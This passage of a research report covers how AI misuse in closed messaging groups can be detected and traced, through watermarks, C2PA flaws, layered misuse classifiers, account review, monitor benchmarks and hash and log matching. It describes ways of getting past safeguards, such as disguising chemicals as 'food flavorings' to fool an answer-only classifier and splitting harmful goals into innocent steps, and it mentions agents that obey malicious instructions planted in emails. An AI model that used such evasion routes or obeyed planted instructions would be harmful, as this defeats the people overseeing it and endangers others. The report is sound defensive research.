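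A proposed joint check looks for both a watermark and a valid manifest, and sorts images into four groups: neither signal, only a watermark, only a valid manifest, or both. For images with both, it also checks whether the manifest records that AI was used. The check correctly classified all 3,500 test images, including 1,500 that had gone through compression, cropping or a simulated screenshot before signing.

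That perfect score shows that the check can read and compare the two signals, which is easier than finding out where a picture came from. If an AI picture has a manifest describing a human edit and no watermark, the check will classify it as an authenticated photograph. The test also used a single watermark whose hidden message the researchers already knew, which an investigator seldom would.

A contradiction can also be innocent, as when a photographer uses AI to brighten the sky in a real picture. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) sensibly treats such a contradiction as a reason for a person to investigate. In most closed groups there will be no contradiction to find, because the app will already have removed the manifest.

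### Weaknesses in C2PA's guarantees

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) presents the first formal analysis of C2PA's core protocols, using mathematical models to look for ways an attacker could defeat them. It concludes that version 2.2 of the standard does not achieve its own security goals.

The software that signs a file and the software that checks it can differ on the trusted timestamp, so an attacker could change the timestamp. This would matter for a photo of a fire whose caption depends on whether the fire happened last night or last year. Checking software that conformed to the standard also accepted manifests signed with certificates already known to be compromised, so someone with a stolen key could keep signing fakes.

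Different checking tools gave different results for the same picture. In a companion article of the same title, Golaszewski (2026) also shows how to alter part of a file without breaking its signature. The standard lets a signer exclude some bytes from the hash, partly so that people can remove private details later. Google's Pixel 10 Pro excludes the location, and the researchers changed the location in one of its photographs without invalidating the manifest.

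C2PA has fixed some of these flaws. Version 2.3 adopted several of the team's suggestions, and Young and colleagues write that the conformance programme now enforces security levels for certificates. The version of the programme that Golaszewski and colleagues examined certified products without any technical review. But these flaws matter less to a group member than compression, which removes good and bad manifests alike.

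### What stripping protects

Apps have a good reason to remove metadata. Citizen Evidence Lab teaches investigators how to preserve it, but also warns that a photograph's time, location and device number can together expose the person who took it. A protester who posts a picture of police violence in a group of 300 people may not know everyone in it, and any member could pass the file to the authorities.

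Manifests can make this worse because they can include precise locations and details about creators, as Kaye and Dixon (2025) note in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*. Anyone can edit ordinary Exif data, so a photographer has some room to deny a location recorded there, but a signed location is harder to deny. C2PA allows people to remove sensitive details and asks companies to make the system optional, but Kaye and Dixon warn that actual products could override these protections. WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, based partly on the experience of journalists and human rights defenders, also argues that without proper safeguards, such systems could increase surveillance.

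Leaving the manifest out also has a drawback. Kaye and Dixon point out that its absence can count against a picture, so people may trust the evidence less if a photographer removes the manifest for safety.

This conflict is more serious for cameras than for AI models. An AI picture of a station has no camera location to reveal, and a label with only the company's name would reveal little to a group about the person who requested the picture. An app could keep that label and discard all other metadata. But the label could expose the person if it also included a unique number that the provider can match to an account.

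### Labelling laws

Four large jurisdictions now require AI companies to mark what their models produce, but most of these laws stop short of private conversations.

| Jurisdiction | Dates | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | In force since 2 August 2026; a deal in May 2026 gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add marks | Providers put machine-readable marks on text, images, sound and video; professional users disclose deepfakes |
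| California | Providers since 2 August 2026, after a delay from January; large platforms from 1 January 2027 | Providers put hidden disclosures in images, video and sound; platforms show provenance data and do not knowingly strip it where that is feasible |
| China | In force since 1 September 2025 | Providers add visible labels and metadata; platforms check uploads and label AI content |
| India | In force since 20 February 2026 | AI tools label synthetic images, sound and video; large social networks ask users to declare such content |

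The EU's marking duty applies to the provider wherever the output ends up, but it doesn't require WhatsApp or Signal to preserve the mark. The duty to disclose deepfakes exempts personal, non-professional use, so it doesn't apply to most people who post in a chat. A code of practice accompanies the law. In *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated content*, CEPIC expects the code to let outside developers build automatic checks that work even after a picture has lost its metadata. Signatories would provide detection through a free programming interface. Google had held back this kind of access for fear of helping attackers.

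The duties that China and India place on platforms mainly concern content that users publish. India's government said the declaration duty in its draft rules would not apply to private or unpublished content.

WhatsApp seems to make a similar distinction. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out AI content label for channels on Android* reports a new label for channels, which broadcast to followers, that helps administrators meet their legal duties. Administrators have to add the label by hand. Plain text appears to be exempt, according to Digital Trends' *WhatsApp is making it easier for channel admins to label AI-generated posts*.

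California's 2027 rules could go further. They cover "mass messaging platforms" that have more than two million monthly users and are also "public-facing", but it is unclear whether an app full of private groups qualifies. If it does, WhatsApp may have to stop discarding manifests when it compresses photos, or show that keeping them isn't technically feasible. That would be hard to show, since WhatsApp's document mode already keeps them.

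## Classifiers and account review on the provider's side

Watermarks and signed metadata help only if somebody checks a copy of an output. A provider can look for misuse earlier, while the request and the answer are still on its own systems.

The provider usually checks conversations for misuse in stages. A classifier that needs little compute scores every exchange, and a stronger model rereads the few it flags. Software may then summarise what the same user has asked for over days or weeks, so that a person reads only the most worrying cases. That person can dismiss the flag, warn the user, ban the account or open an investigation into linked accounts.

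### Screening every exchange

Anthropic has published detailed figures for its Constitutional Classifiers, which stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic generates training examples for the classifiers from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what the model may help with.

An earlier version used one classifier for the request and another that read only the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers exploited this. Some got the model to call chemicals "food flavorings", so the answer looked innocent to a classifier that had not seen the request. The newer versions read the request and the answer together.

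The latest version works in three steps:

1. As Claude writes, a small program called a linear probe reads the numbers that Claude computes internally on the way to each word. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a harm score. This costs almost nothing, because Claude has to compute the numbers anyway.
2. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier built from a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange.
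3. The system combines the two scores, with a weight of 55% for the probe and 45% for the classifier, and stops the answer if the result is too high.

During training, the probe's score is an average over 16 tokens, so one alarming word has little effect by itself.

Anthropic ran this system alongside real Claude traffic for a month from December 2025. Out of every million exchanges, the probe sent about 55,000 to the classifier, and the system marked about 500 for refusal. Paid testers also tried to break it and three other versions:

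| System | Computing cost (earlier version = 100) | Serious breaches per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

A serious breach was an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about these weapons. The figure of 5.1 comes from a single breach in about 198,000 attempts, so the improvement over the two versions above it could be luck, but the fall in cost is much too large to be explained that way.

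The refusal rate of 0.05% counts correct refusals as well as mistakes, so it isn't exactly the false-positive rate. But hardly anyone asks Claude for help with a nerve agent, so most refusals were probably mistakes, and the false-positive rate can't be much above 0.05%.

The share of real misuse that gets through is harder to measure because nobody has a list of the attempts the system missed. The nearest substitute is a set of about 7,000 exchanges in which testers tried to get weapons information. Only about 1.4% of these attacks succeeded against the probe alone.

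These results are impressive but cover a narrow subject. A request for help with a nerve agent has recognisable technical content, but a poster of a horseman beside a lion does not. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions new classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development, subjects closer to what bomb plotters ask about. A teenager planning a stabbing might still never mention anything these classifiers are designed to detect.

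*Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, a Microsoft study by Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), gives a better idea of how screening performs when the harm is less clear-cut. The researchers looked for chatbot behaviour that might harm users psychologically, such as claiming to have feelings or to be better than human friends. They also used a lightweight classifier followed by a stronger model. On WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the classifier reduced use of the stronger model by 97.1%.

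On examples that a person had labelled, 86% of the combined system's flags were correct, and it found 76% of the cases. The researchers deliberately included many positive examples in the test, so a larger share of the flags would be wrong in ordinary traffic, where such cases are rarer. Detecting psychological risk, like detecting propaganda, requires judgements about tone and context, although psychological risk is not misuse.

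### Reading a user's conversations together

Some misuse can't be seen in any single exchange. In one of Anthropic's cases, a procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to find suppliers, request quotes and draft tender documents for goods with both civilian and military uses. Each request looked ordinary, but his purpose became clear from briefings in which he told his director how to get around European trade controls.

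OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating text, changing code or building a website, that may be innocent or abusive depending on context. To avoid disrupting ordinary users, OpenAI looks for "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions".

One such pattern came from a Russian-speaking malware developer. ChatGPT refused his openly malicious requests, so he asked for separate pieces of code instead. Each piece had legitimate uses, but he kept working on the same code across conversations and accounts. The accounts appeared to belong to criminals who were posting evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel. Together, the chats and the channel were much stronger evidence of misuse than any of the code.

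Reading the full history of every suspicious account would take too long, so a provider can have a model summarise it. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Anthropic, 2025) describes one method, in which a model summarises each session and then summarises the summaries. A reviewer starts with the overview and opens the original sessions only if something looks wrong. Anthropic developed this for a version of Claude that operates a computer, where thousands of clicks on adverts may be fraud even though a single click means little.

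The same method could help with propaganda. Suppose someone asks for a translation of a sermon on Monday, a picture of a masked rider on Tuesday, and fifty short captions in three languages on Wednesday. On Thursday, they ask for a notice telling followers where to go if a channel disappears. A summary of the week would reveal far more than any one of these requests. But it is built from summaries of the individual requests, so it will miss anything those summaries leave out. If Monday's request is summarized only as "translated a religious text", the weekly summary won't show that the text praised a suicide bomber.

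Anthropic's Clio, which the company introduced in 2024, looks for patterns across many users instead of following one. It has four main steps:

1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details.
2. Software groups summaries with similar meanings into clusters.
3. A model gives each cluster a title and arranges the clusters under broader headings.
4. Analysts see the clusters, but only those large enough that they don't expose an individual.

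Clio is well suited to finding a network of accounts that produce the same kind of spam, even if nobody had thought to look for it. It is much less suited to finding a lone attacker, whose conversation may be unlike anyone else's. The minimum cluster size that protects users' privacy would then hide that conversation too.

Users split their work across accounts and providers, so the full history of one account may show only part of what someone is doing.

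### Whether monitors notice harm in time

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) tests how well monitors track harm that builds up over a long task. The researchers created about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email. In some, the user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking steps. In others, the user is innocent, but the agent follows a malicious instruction in an email or other material it reads.

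The researchers marked a window in each harmful transcript, from when the agent first commits to something harmful until it achieves the attacker's goal. In one example, the agent drafts an email to steal passwords at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A monitor gets credit for timing on this transcript only if its first flag falls between messages 25 and 68.

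They compared 17 monitor set-ups, and allowed each to flag up to 10% of the harmless transcripts. These are some of the results for split-up goals, with Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 as the monitor:

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The agent's action | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation so far | The agent's action | 94% | 43% |
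| The whole conversation so far | The overall intent | 96% | 17% |
| Quotes that a model picks from the conversation | How suspicious the quotes are | 93% | 50% |

Reading the whole conversation raised detection from 78% to 94%, which supports OpenAI's preference for patterns over single exchanges. But even with the best set-up, the first flag fell inside the window only half the time. Nearly all the mistimed flags came too early, often at preparatory steps that were harmless in themselves.

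An early flag may interrupt legitimate work if it stops the agent. If it only puts the account in a queue for review, an early warning is often better than a late one.

The benchmark also treats refusals in a way that is more useful for blocking than for account review. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, the monitors that judged its actions still flagged 28 to 48% of those transcripts on most models. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false alarms because the agent did nothing harmful.

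A provider looking for dangerous users should probably treat many refused requests as useful evidence. Anthropic describes a user linked to China's security services who asked for a report on suppressing unrest. Claude refused, but the user asked again and got guidance that named ten private citizens to target. Flagging the refused request could have led to an investigation before the user tried again.

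Gemma 4 also generated all the agents' replies and their simulated tool results, so the transcripts may be tidier than real misuse. The 10% allowance for false flags is far too high for a public chatbot, because no company could have people review a tenth of its harmless users.

### How many innocent people get flagged

Even an accurate classifier will mostly flag innocent people if the misuse it is looking for is rare. In this illustrative example, only the number of users is real. OpenAI gave ChatGPT's weekly users as 1.2 billion in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). Suppose that one in a million of them, or 1,200 people, are planning violence. A classifier detects 90% of these people and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%:

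- Correct flags: 1,200 × 0.9 = 1,080
- False flags: 1,199,998,800 × 0.001 ≈ 1.2 million

Fewer than one flag in 1,000 is correct. If a reviewer needs ten minutes per flag, reviewing one week's flags would take about 5,000 people a full working week.

Suppose a stronger model rereads the flagged exchanges, keeping 90% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones. A check of each remaining user's account history then keeps 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones.

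| After this stage | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct | Full-time reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 1,080 | 1,200,000 | 0.09% | 5,000 |
| Stronger model | 972 | 12,000 | 7.5% | 54 |
| Account history | 875 | 600 | 59% | 6 |

The extra checks cut the number of reviewers needed from 5,000 to six, but they also discard some people who really are planning violence. The first classifier misses 120 of the 1,200 people planning violence, and the full system misses 325, more than a quarter. Even with the extra checks, about four in ten of the people whose conversations reach a reviewer are innocent.

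The example optimistically assumes that the stronger model can remove 99% of the false flags. If the classifier wrongly flags a crime novelist's murder scene, the stronger model may make the same mistake for the same reason. If the stronger model removed only 90% of the false flags, 6,000 innocent people would remain flagged after the history check, and only 13% of the final flags would be correct.

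Combining checks is more useful when they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe agreed less with a separate classifier than two separate classifiers agreed with each other, and that combining the probe with a classifier gave the best protection. Account history may help in a similar way because it adds new information. If a user asks for a murder scene, for example, forty earlier chapters of the same novel would explain the request. But new accounts have no history, and reviewing older chats requires the provider to keep them, which reduces users' privacy.

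The number of innocent people flagged also depends on whether the error rate applies to users or to messages. If each harmless user sends 50 messages a week and each message has an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag, about 5% of these users (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) would be flagged at least once a week. That is nearly 60 million people instead of 1.2 million.

Monitoring may wrongly flag people who are trying to protect themselves. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as they use it to run them. A message that promises guaranteed profits may come from a scammer who wants it translated or from a target who wants to know whether it is genuine. If a mother pasted in a violent text from her son's Discord server and asked what it meant, a classifier that reacted only to the text would treat her like someone who supports the violence.

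### Human review and bans

A human reviewer can notice that the mother is asking for help, or that a supposed novelist keeps asking about the opening hours of a real synagogue. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*, OpenAI sends conversations to human reviewers when its systems detect someone planning to harm others, and the reviewers can refer imminent threats to the police.

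Investigators can also look beyond the flagged conversation. When Anthropic identifies an influence operation, it bans the accounts and uses what it learned to build detectors for that group's habits. These detectors can help identify the group if it returns, provided its habits haven't changed.

A ban may not keep a determined user away for long. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it, but the operator was back within days.

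A ban also cannot undo what a user has already made. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to design a mass surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, but the system kept running because it used models on its own computers. Similarly, banning a user who makes propaganda may prevent new posters, but the provider can't delete those already shared in a closed group from members' phones.

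### What the provider cannot infer

Anthropic writes that it can no longer see an influence operation once the operation goes live. The company then relies on public reporting, open-source research and data from other companies to find out what happened to the content.

A provider can tell little from content about how many people it will reach. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network, that used ChatGPT to write batches of short comments for X and Telegram. Some AI-written posts in the operation got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, a difference OpenAI could not have predicted from ChatGPT's records of the text. OpenAI thinks views depended more on the posting accounts' popularity than on the use of AI.

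Investigators may never learn how many people saw content shared in closed groups. Anthropic was able to match one of Claude's texts to a post with about 2,000 views because the post was on a public Telegram channel. The company rates each operation's reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one community on one platform up to much wider public exposure. An operation that spread through hundreds of private WhatsApp groups might get a low rating because no investigator had seen it there.

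A user's purpose is just as hard to infer. A scholar, a journalist, a content moderator and an Islamic State supporter might all ask for a translation of the same *nasheed*. "Take back our streets" could be a slogan for a residents' campaign against speeding or for a march on a hotel housing asylum seekers. A meme may break no rule until someone posts it with a threatening caption.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users, probably in China, who asked ChatGPT for comic strips about rising electricity prices, based on reporting by a legitimate American newspaper. An American worried about her bills could have asked for the same thing. The deception occurred when fake accounts posing as Americans posted the comics on X. OpenAI could infer the purpose from the users' other ChatGPT activity, which included uploading a report on strategies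 for influencing public opinion in one case.

The accounts don't always contain such helpful evidence. Anthropic found that a Chinese company had used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, and that these characters had chatted with at least 25,000 real users in two weeks. The company's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-play app. No single conversation showed that the apps advertised the characters as human or charged people to keep talking to them, so a reviewer who read a hundred chats might have seen nothing worse than flirting.

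Sometimes the provider can read closed-group messages that the messaging service cannot. One user, apparently acting in the Chinese government's interests, gave Claude messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. He wanted to build profiles of Uyghurs in Syria and find people he could recruit as informants. An Iranian user analysed an export from a private Telegram group with 244 members.

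The encryption on those WhatsApp groups no longer protected members' messages once someone had copied them into Claude. Anthropic could then detect the surveillance, but the members being watched had never agreed to share anything with an AI company. If a provider keeps the spy's conversations with Claude as evidence, it also keeps the members' messages.

### How providers found the cases they have published

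The companies' threat reports show what account review can find but often omit what first made an investigator look. The table covers cases involving Telegram or WhatsApp, including one from OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026).

| Case | Use of Telegram or WhatsApp | First clue |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic (Anthropic) | Telegram channels amplified the material | Outside: a tip from the research group INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner |
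| Scams run from Cambodia (OpenAI) | Scammers messaged targets on both apps | Outside: a lead from WhatsApp |
| Articles for Russian state media (Anthropic) | Some appeared on Telegram channels | Inside: Anthropic's own detection |
| Impersonation of an Iranian activist (Anthropic) | A cloned Telegram account wrote to his contacts | Inside: an Anthropic investigation |
| Surveillance of Uyghurs in Syria (Anthropic) | Messages came from groups on both apps | Not stated |
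| Fake dating service for Indonesian men (OpenAI) | Scammers moved targets to Telegram | Not stated |

The impersonation case shows how a provider can see misuse that its targets may not notice. People linked to an Iranian opposition group had Claude read roughly 8,400 of a real activist's Telegram posts and copy his style. They then used Claude to hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not know they were talking to an AI-assisted account, so they had no reason to report it. But Anthropic's investigators could find the instructions to imitate him in the users' conversations with Claude.

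In the Cambodian case, scammers used ChatGPT to write and translate romantic messages, fake investment offers and threats from imaginary police officers. OpenAI had all of those requests on its own systems but began investigating only after WhatsApp gave it a lead. A messaging company may notice an account even when it can't read the account's chats. Following WhatsApp's lead, OpenAI found a network of accounts that may have contacted hundreds of people.

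AI companies can also share leads. After OpenAI told Anthropic about related activity on ChatGPT, Anthropic found a user who was producing fake grassroots tweets about Kenyan politics in batches of fifty.

These cases, two of which began inside the company and two outside, are not a sound basis for calculating a success rate. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel activity it had found, not a typical sample, and the reports leave out every operation that nobody noticed. "Inside" is also vague, because an internal investigation might have begun with a classifier's flag, an analyst's search or a link to an account the company had already banned. Providers could make these reports much more informative by stating the first clue in each case and how long the account had been active by then.

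The reports are weakest as evidence about terrorist propaganda. Anthropic's report covers seven kinds of harm: hacking, covert influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, misuse of biology, work on conventional weapons, and distillation (using Claude's answers to train a rival model). Terrorist propaganda is not among them. Anthropic may look for it without publishing the results, but the report can't show how often Anthropic detects such propaganda.

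Influence operations are the closest comparison to misuse in closed groups, but they are probably easier for a provider to find. The people behind them often produce large amounts of material over months, reuse the same instructions and write reports for their employers. When a teenager asks for one cartoon of a masked horseman and posts it on a private Discord server, the provider sees only a single request for a cartoon.

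## Tracing a message from a group back to a model account

When a copy of a harmful output leaves the closed group, a provider that missed the original request can compare the copy with its records to look for the account that requested the output.

### What leaves the group

When a group member reports an image on WhatsApp, the report goes to WhatsApp, not to the AI company, so the company cannot start tracing the image until somebody passes it on. The search also depends on what that person provides. WhatsApp's reviewers have a compressed copy and the sender's phone number. A journalist who is protecting a source may offer only a screenshot. Researchers who collect donated chats have copies with blurred faces and no names. Police with a seized phone may have the original file and a record of the minute it arrived.

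Whoever holds the copy also has to know which company to ask. A watermark or manifest may name the company, but otherwise they may have to try several. They could send each company a hash instead of the picture, so that companies that had nothing to do with the picture wouldn't see it. This works only if all the companies calculate hashes the same way.

### Matching a picture

The simplest check compares cryptographic hashes. If the provider stored a hash of every image file it returned, a copy with the same hash is almost certainly the same file. But most apps recompress photos, so this check mainly helps with pictures that people sent as documents or left untouched on a device.

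A perceptual hash tolerates such changes because it describes what the picture looks like. *Perceptual hashing technology*, from the British communications regulator Ofcom, gives a simple example. A program divides a picture into 25 parts and writes a 1 or a 0 for each, depending on whether it is brighter or darker than the average. Compression hardly affects which parts are bright, so the 25 digits stay nearly the same. To compare two pictures, the program counts the digits that differ.

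Meta's PDQ, a widely used perceptual hash, has 256 digits and describes the picture as a set of waves of light and dark. longform.social's *Similarity at scale* shows what happened to the PDQ hash of one picture after various changes:

| Change to the picture | Digits that changed, out of 256 |
|---|---|
| Compression | 2 |
| Resizing | 10 |
| Added noise | 14 |
| Cropping | 18 |
| A different picture | 120 |

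One picture can't establish error rates, but the gap between 18 and 120 shows why the method works. If the hash digits of unrelated pictures were like coin flips, two hashes would differ in about 128 places, with a standard deviation of 8. If a provider accepted up to 30 differences as a match, that limit would be about 12 standard deviations below the average, so chance would almost never produce a match, even among billions of stored pictures.

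The false matches come from pictures that look alike. Extremist posters often share a flag, a layout or a masked figure in the middle, and two people who use the same popular prompt may get similar compositions. The provider can therefore use a match to find which log entries to look at, but someone still has to compare the pictures.

Screenshots are harder to match than compressed copies because they include strips of the app's interface, which shift the picture within the frame. Software would have to find the picture and crop away the rest before calculating the hash. If someone translates the caption, the hash should still match when the caption is a small part of the picture, but it may not when the picture is mostly text.

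Perceptual hashes take up little space. A PDQ hash is 32 bytes long, so the hashes of a billion pictures would fit into 32 gigabytes. A provider could delete its users' pictures after a month and keep the hashes for years, each with an account number and a time. But it would then have no original to compare with the copy. Anyone who could make the provider search the hashes could also find out who had made a picture long after that person had deleted it.

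### Searching the log for a text

For text, the provider can search its output log. A passage copied without changes is easy to find. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the search would still work after another AI model had reworded the text.

Their method has four steps:

1. The provider turns each of its outputs into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text, and stores it.
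2. It turns the suspicious text into a vector in the same way.
3. It calculates how similar this vector is to every stored one and keeps the highest score.
4. If the score is above a threshold, the provider treats the text as its own model's work.

The score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

score = max over *i* of (**y′** · **y**ᵢ) / (|**y′**| |**y**ᵢ|)

Here **y′** is the vector of the suspicious text and **y**ᵢ is the vector of stored output *i*. An exact copy scores 1, and a paraphrase scores somewhat less. Krishna and colleagues also tried BM25, an older search method that matches shared words, giving rare ones more weight. It worked better than comparing meanings, presumably because even a thorough paraphrase keeps names and unusual terms.

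One experiment used two databases, each with 15 million outputs from a model trained on either Project Gutenberg books or Wikipedia. It searched them for matches to paraphrases of about 2,000 of the outputs, using a threshold that wrongly matched 1% of human-written texts. The search found 97.3% of the paraphrases in the book database and 80.4% in the Wikipedia database. In a smaller test on answers from an older model, GPT-2 XL, the search method BM25 found 97.8% of the most heavily reworded texts, while a watermark detector found 55.8%.

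As the databases grew from one million to 15 million outputs, the detection rate fell by only one percentage point for books but from 90.0% to 80.4% for Wikipedia. Encyclopaedia entries probably resemble one another more than passages from novels do. Propaganda may be closer to Wikipedia in this respect, since its writers repeat the same grievances and slogans.

Short texts were much harder to find. With only 20 tokens, BM25 found less than a quarter of the paraphrases, and its results kept improving until around 50 tokens. It still needs less text than a typical watermark, which may need well over 100 tokens, but many chat messages are shorter than 50.

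A large provider's log would be far bigger than these databases. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users received ten answers a week, the log would grow by 12 billion outputs a week, 800 times the size of Krishna and colleagues' largest database. Storage would be manageable, since at their estimate of 5 terabytes per trillion tokens, a week of 500-token answers would take up about 30 terabytes. Accuracy at that size is unknown. Krishna and colleagues expected that only a provider could test it, because they estimated that collecting even a billion ChatGPT answers would cost an outsider $1 million. No provider appears to have published such a test.

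An investigator can use dates to narrow the search. If a text about the Belfast stabbing of 8 June 2026 reached a group on 10 June, it must have been written between those dates, so the provider needs to search only two or three days of its log.

Repeated rewording is a more serious problem. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) cites an experiment in which five rounds of paraphrasing cut the accuracy of log search by 75%. It isn't clear whether the paraphrased texts kept their original meaning, and a propagandist might not want to use one that didn't. Translation defeats BM25 in one step because the original and the translation share hardly any words. The provider would have to translate the text back or compare meanings across languages.

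Krishna and colleagues asked only whether a text came from a particular model, which is easier than finding the account. Models can also repeat famous passages from training data, such as the Gettysburg Address. If an extremist post quotes a well-known religious text, the search might return every user who asked the model for it, even if the poster copied it from a book.

| Method | What the provider must have kept | Recompression or light editing | Screenshot | Translation |
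|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | A hash of each output, with account and time | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Perceptual hash | A perceptual hash of each image, with account and time | Usually matches | Should match once software crops the picture out | Matches if the words are a small part of the picture |
| Output log search | The text of each output, or a searchable index of it | Usually matches | Matches once software reads the words | Needs a translation back or a search by meaning |
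| Account mark in the output | A list connecting marks to accounts | Usually survives in images, less often in text | Usually survives in images, lost in text unless someone retypes it exactly | Usually lost in text |

Each of these records has to last until a copy surfaces. That may take days for a poster advertising Friday's march, or a year for a manifesto found only after an attack. Whether the record still exists by then depends on how long the provider is allowed to keep chats under the law and its own rules.

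### Identifying the model from how it talks

Suppose a suspected scammer in a WhatsApp chat seems to be a chatbot. The company behind it is unknown, and only that company can search its logs. In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tried to identify such chatbots from ordinary conversation alone.

In one study, a "detective" chatbot talked to other chatbots about subjects such as customer service complaints. A program that counted words, letter sequences and stylistic habits needed only a few turns of conversation to identify which of six models the other chatbot ran on, and it was right 98% of the time. Guessing would have been right about 17% of the time. All six were small or fairly old models, and the program had to choose one of them, so it would name the wrong model if the chatbot ran on a seventh.

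White and colleagues also trained a program to judge whether two conversations came from the same chatbot, meaning the same model with the same hidden instructions. Their measure was the chance that the program scores a matching pair higher than a non-matching one, where 50% is no better than guessing. For instructions the program had never seen, the result was 77% with one pair of conversations and 94% with 50 conversations from each chatbot. On real chats with suspected scammers on WhatsApp, Bluesky and Truth Social, the result was 87%.

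An investigator could use this method to link scam chats and decide which provider to ask, but it can't identify an account. Thousands of customers may use the same model. A gang could run one set of instructions through twenty accounts, or sell the instructions to another gang, and either way the chats would look like the work of a single chatbot. The provider holds the details that distinguish the accounts, such as email addresses, payments and login times, and these don't appear in the conversation. The method also needs a conversation to analyze, so it is little help with content such as a poster.

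### One poster and three log entries

Imagine that a woman in a WhatsApp group sees a poster of a masked man with a torch, telling people to gather outside a hotel at seven on Friday evening. She reports it on Thursday. WhatsApp's reviewers suspect that AI made it and send a copy to a provider. The provider calculates the copy's PDQ hash and searches for stored hashes that differ in 30 digits or fewer. It finds three:

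| Account | Digits that differ | Date | What the log records |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | Tuesday, 14:05 | The model returned the picture |
| B | 2 | Wednesday, 21:40 | The user uploaded the picture |
| C | 27 | Five weeks earlier | The model returned the picture |

B's upload is by far the closest match, but B did not make the poster. Somebody trimmed its edges before posting it in the group. B, a worried neighbour, received the trimmed version and uploaded it to ask whether the gathering was real. The copy that WhatsApp sent is also trimmed, so it resembles B's upload more than the original. A reviewer who simply took the best match would wrongly accuse B of making the poster.

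The provider can avoid this mistake by logging whether each picture was given to the model or generated by it. It should then compare the pictures themselves. C's picture shows a masked man in the same pose, but the flames are shaped differently and there is no writing. C had used a popular prompt and got a similar result.

That leaves A. The provider then checks whether A received the poster before the group did, because otherwise A could not have been the source. WhatsApp's reviewers say the poster reached the group at 16:30 on Tuesday, more than two hours after the model returned it to A.

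A might also have uploaded someone else's finished poster and asked the model to sharpen it. The model's output in the log would then be almost the same picture, and A would look like its creator. To check for this, the provider reads the whole conversation. A attached nothing, described the poster in words and asked for three corrections, including one to the spelling of the hotel's name. This suggests that A made the poster, because someone who had only received it would not have earlier drafts with the name misspelled.

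The provider now has good evidence that somebody using account A made the poster, but it doesn't know who posted it. WhatsApp has the sender's phone number, and the provider may have one for A. If the numbers match, the case that A's user posted it is much stronger. If they differ, A's user may have given the poster to a friend or posted it in another group, where a stranger copied it.

If A had deleted the conversation and the provider had erased its records, the search would return only B and C, with B as a nearly perfect match. Deleting records protects users in general, but here it would remove the evidence that clears B. A provider should therefore never treat an account as the creator just because it is the only match left.

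### Databases of hashes and signals

The provider in this example learns who posted the message only because WhatsApp shares that information. Several organisations exist to make this kind of sharing routine, though they were designed mostly for social media companies.

| Channel | Main subject | What companies share | Use in finding a model account |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIFCT's hash database | Terrorism | Hashes and labels, no user data | Can show that a picture is known, but not who made it |
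| GIFCT's Signals Community of Practice | Terrorism | Knowledge about detection and sharing | Indirect |
| Lantern | Child sexual exploitation | Links, hashes, keywords, AI prompts and account details | Direct, when a signal includes account details |
| Frontier Model Forum | AI safety in general | Best practice and safety information | Indirect |
| Direct exchange | Any | Whatever the two companies agree on and the law allows | Direct |

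GIFCT's *Technical Products* describes the organization's database as a collection of hashes of known content produced by terrorist entities. According to GIFCT, the database includes exact and perceptual hashes, and members can label items and say whether they agree with other members' labels. *Our Impact in 2024* (GIFCT, 2025) reports that the database covered 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts by the end of 2024.

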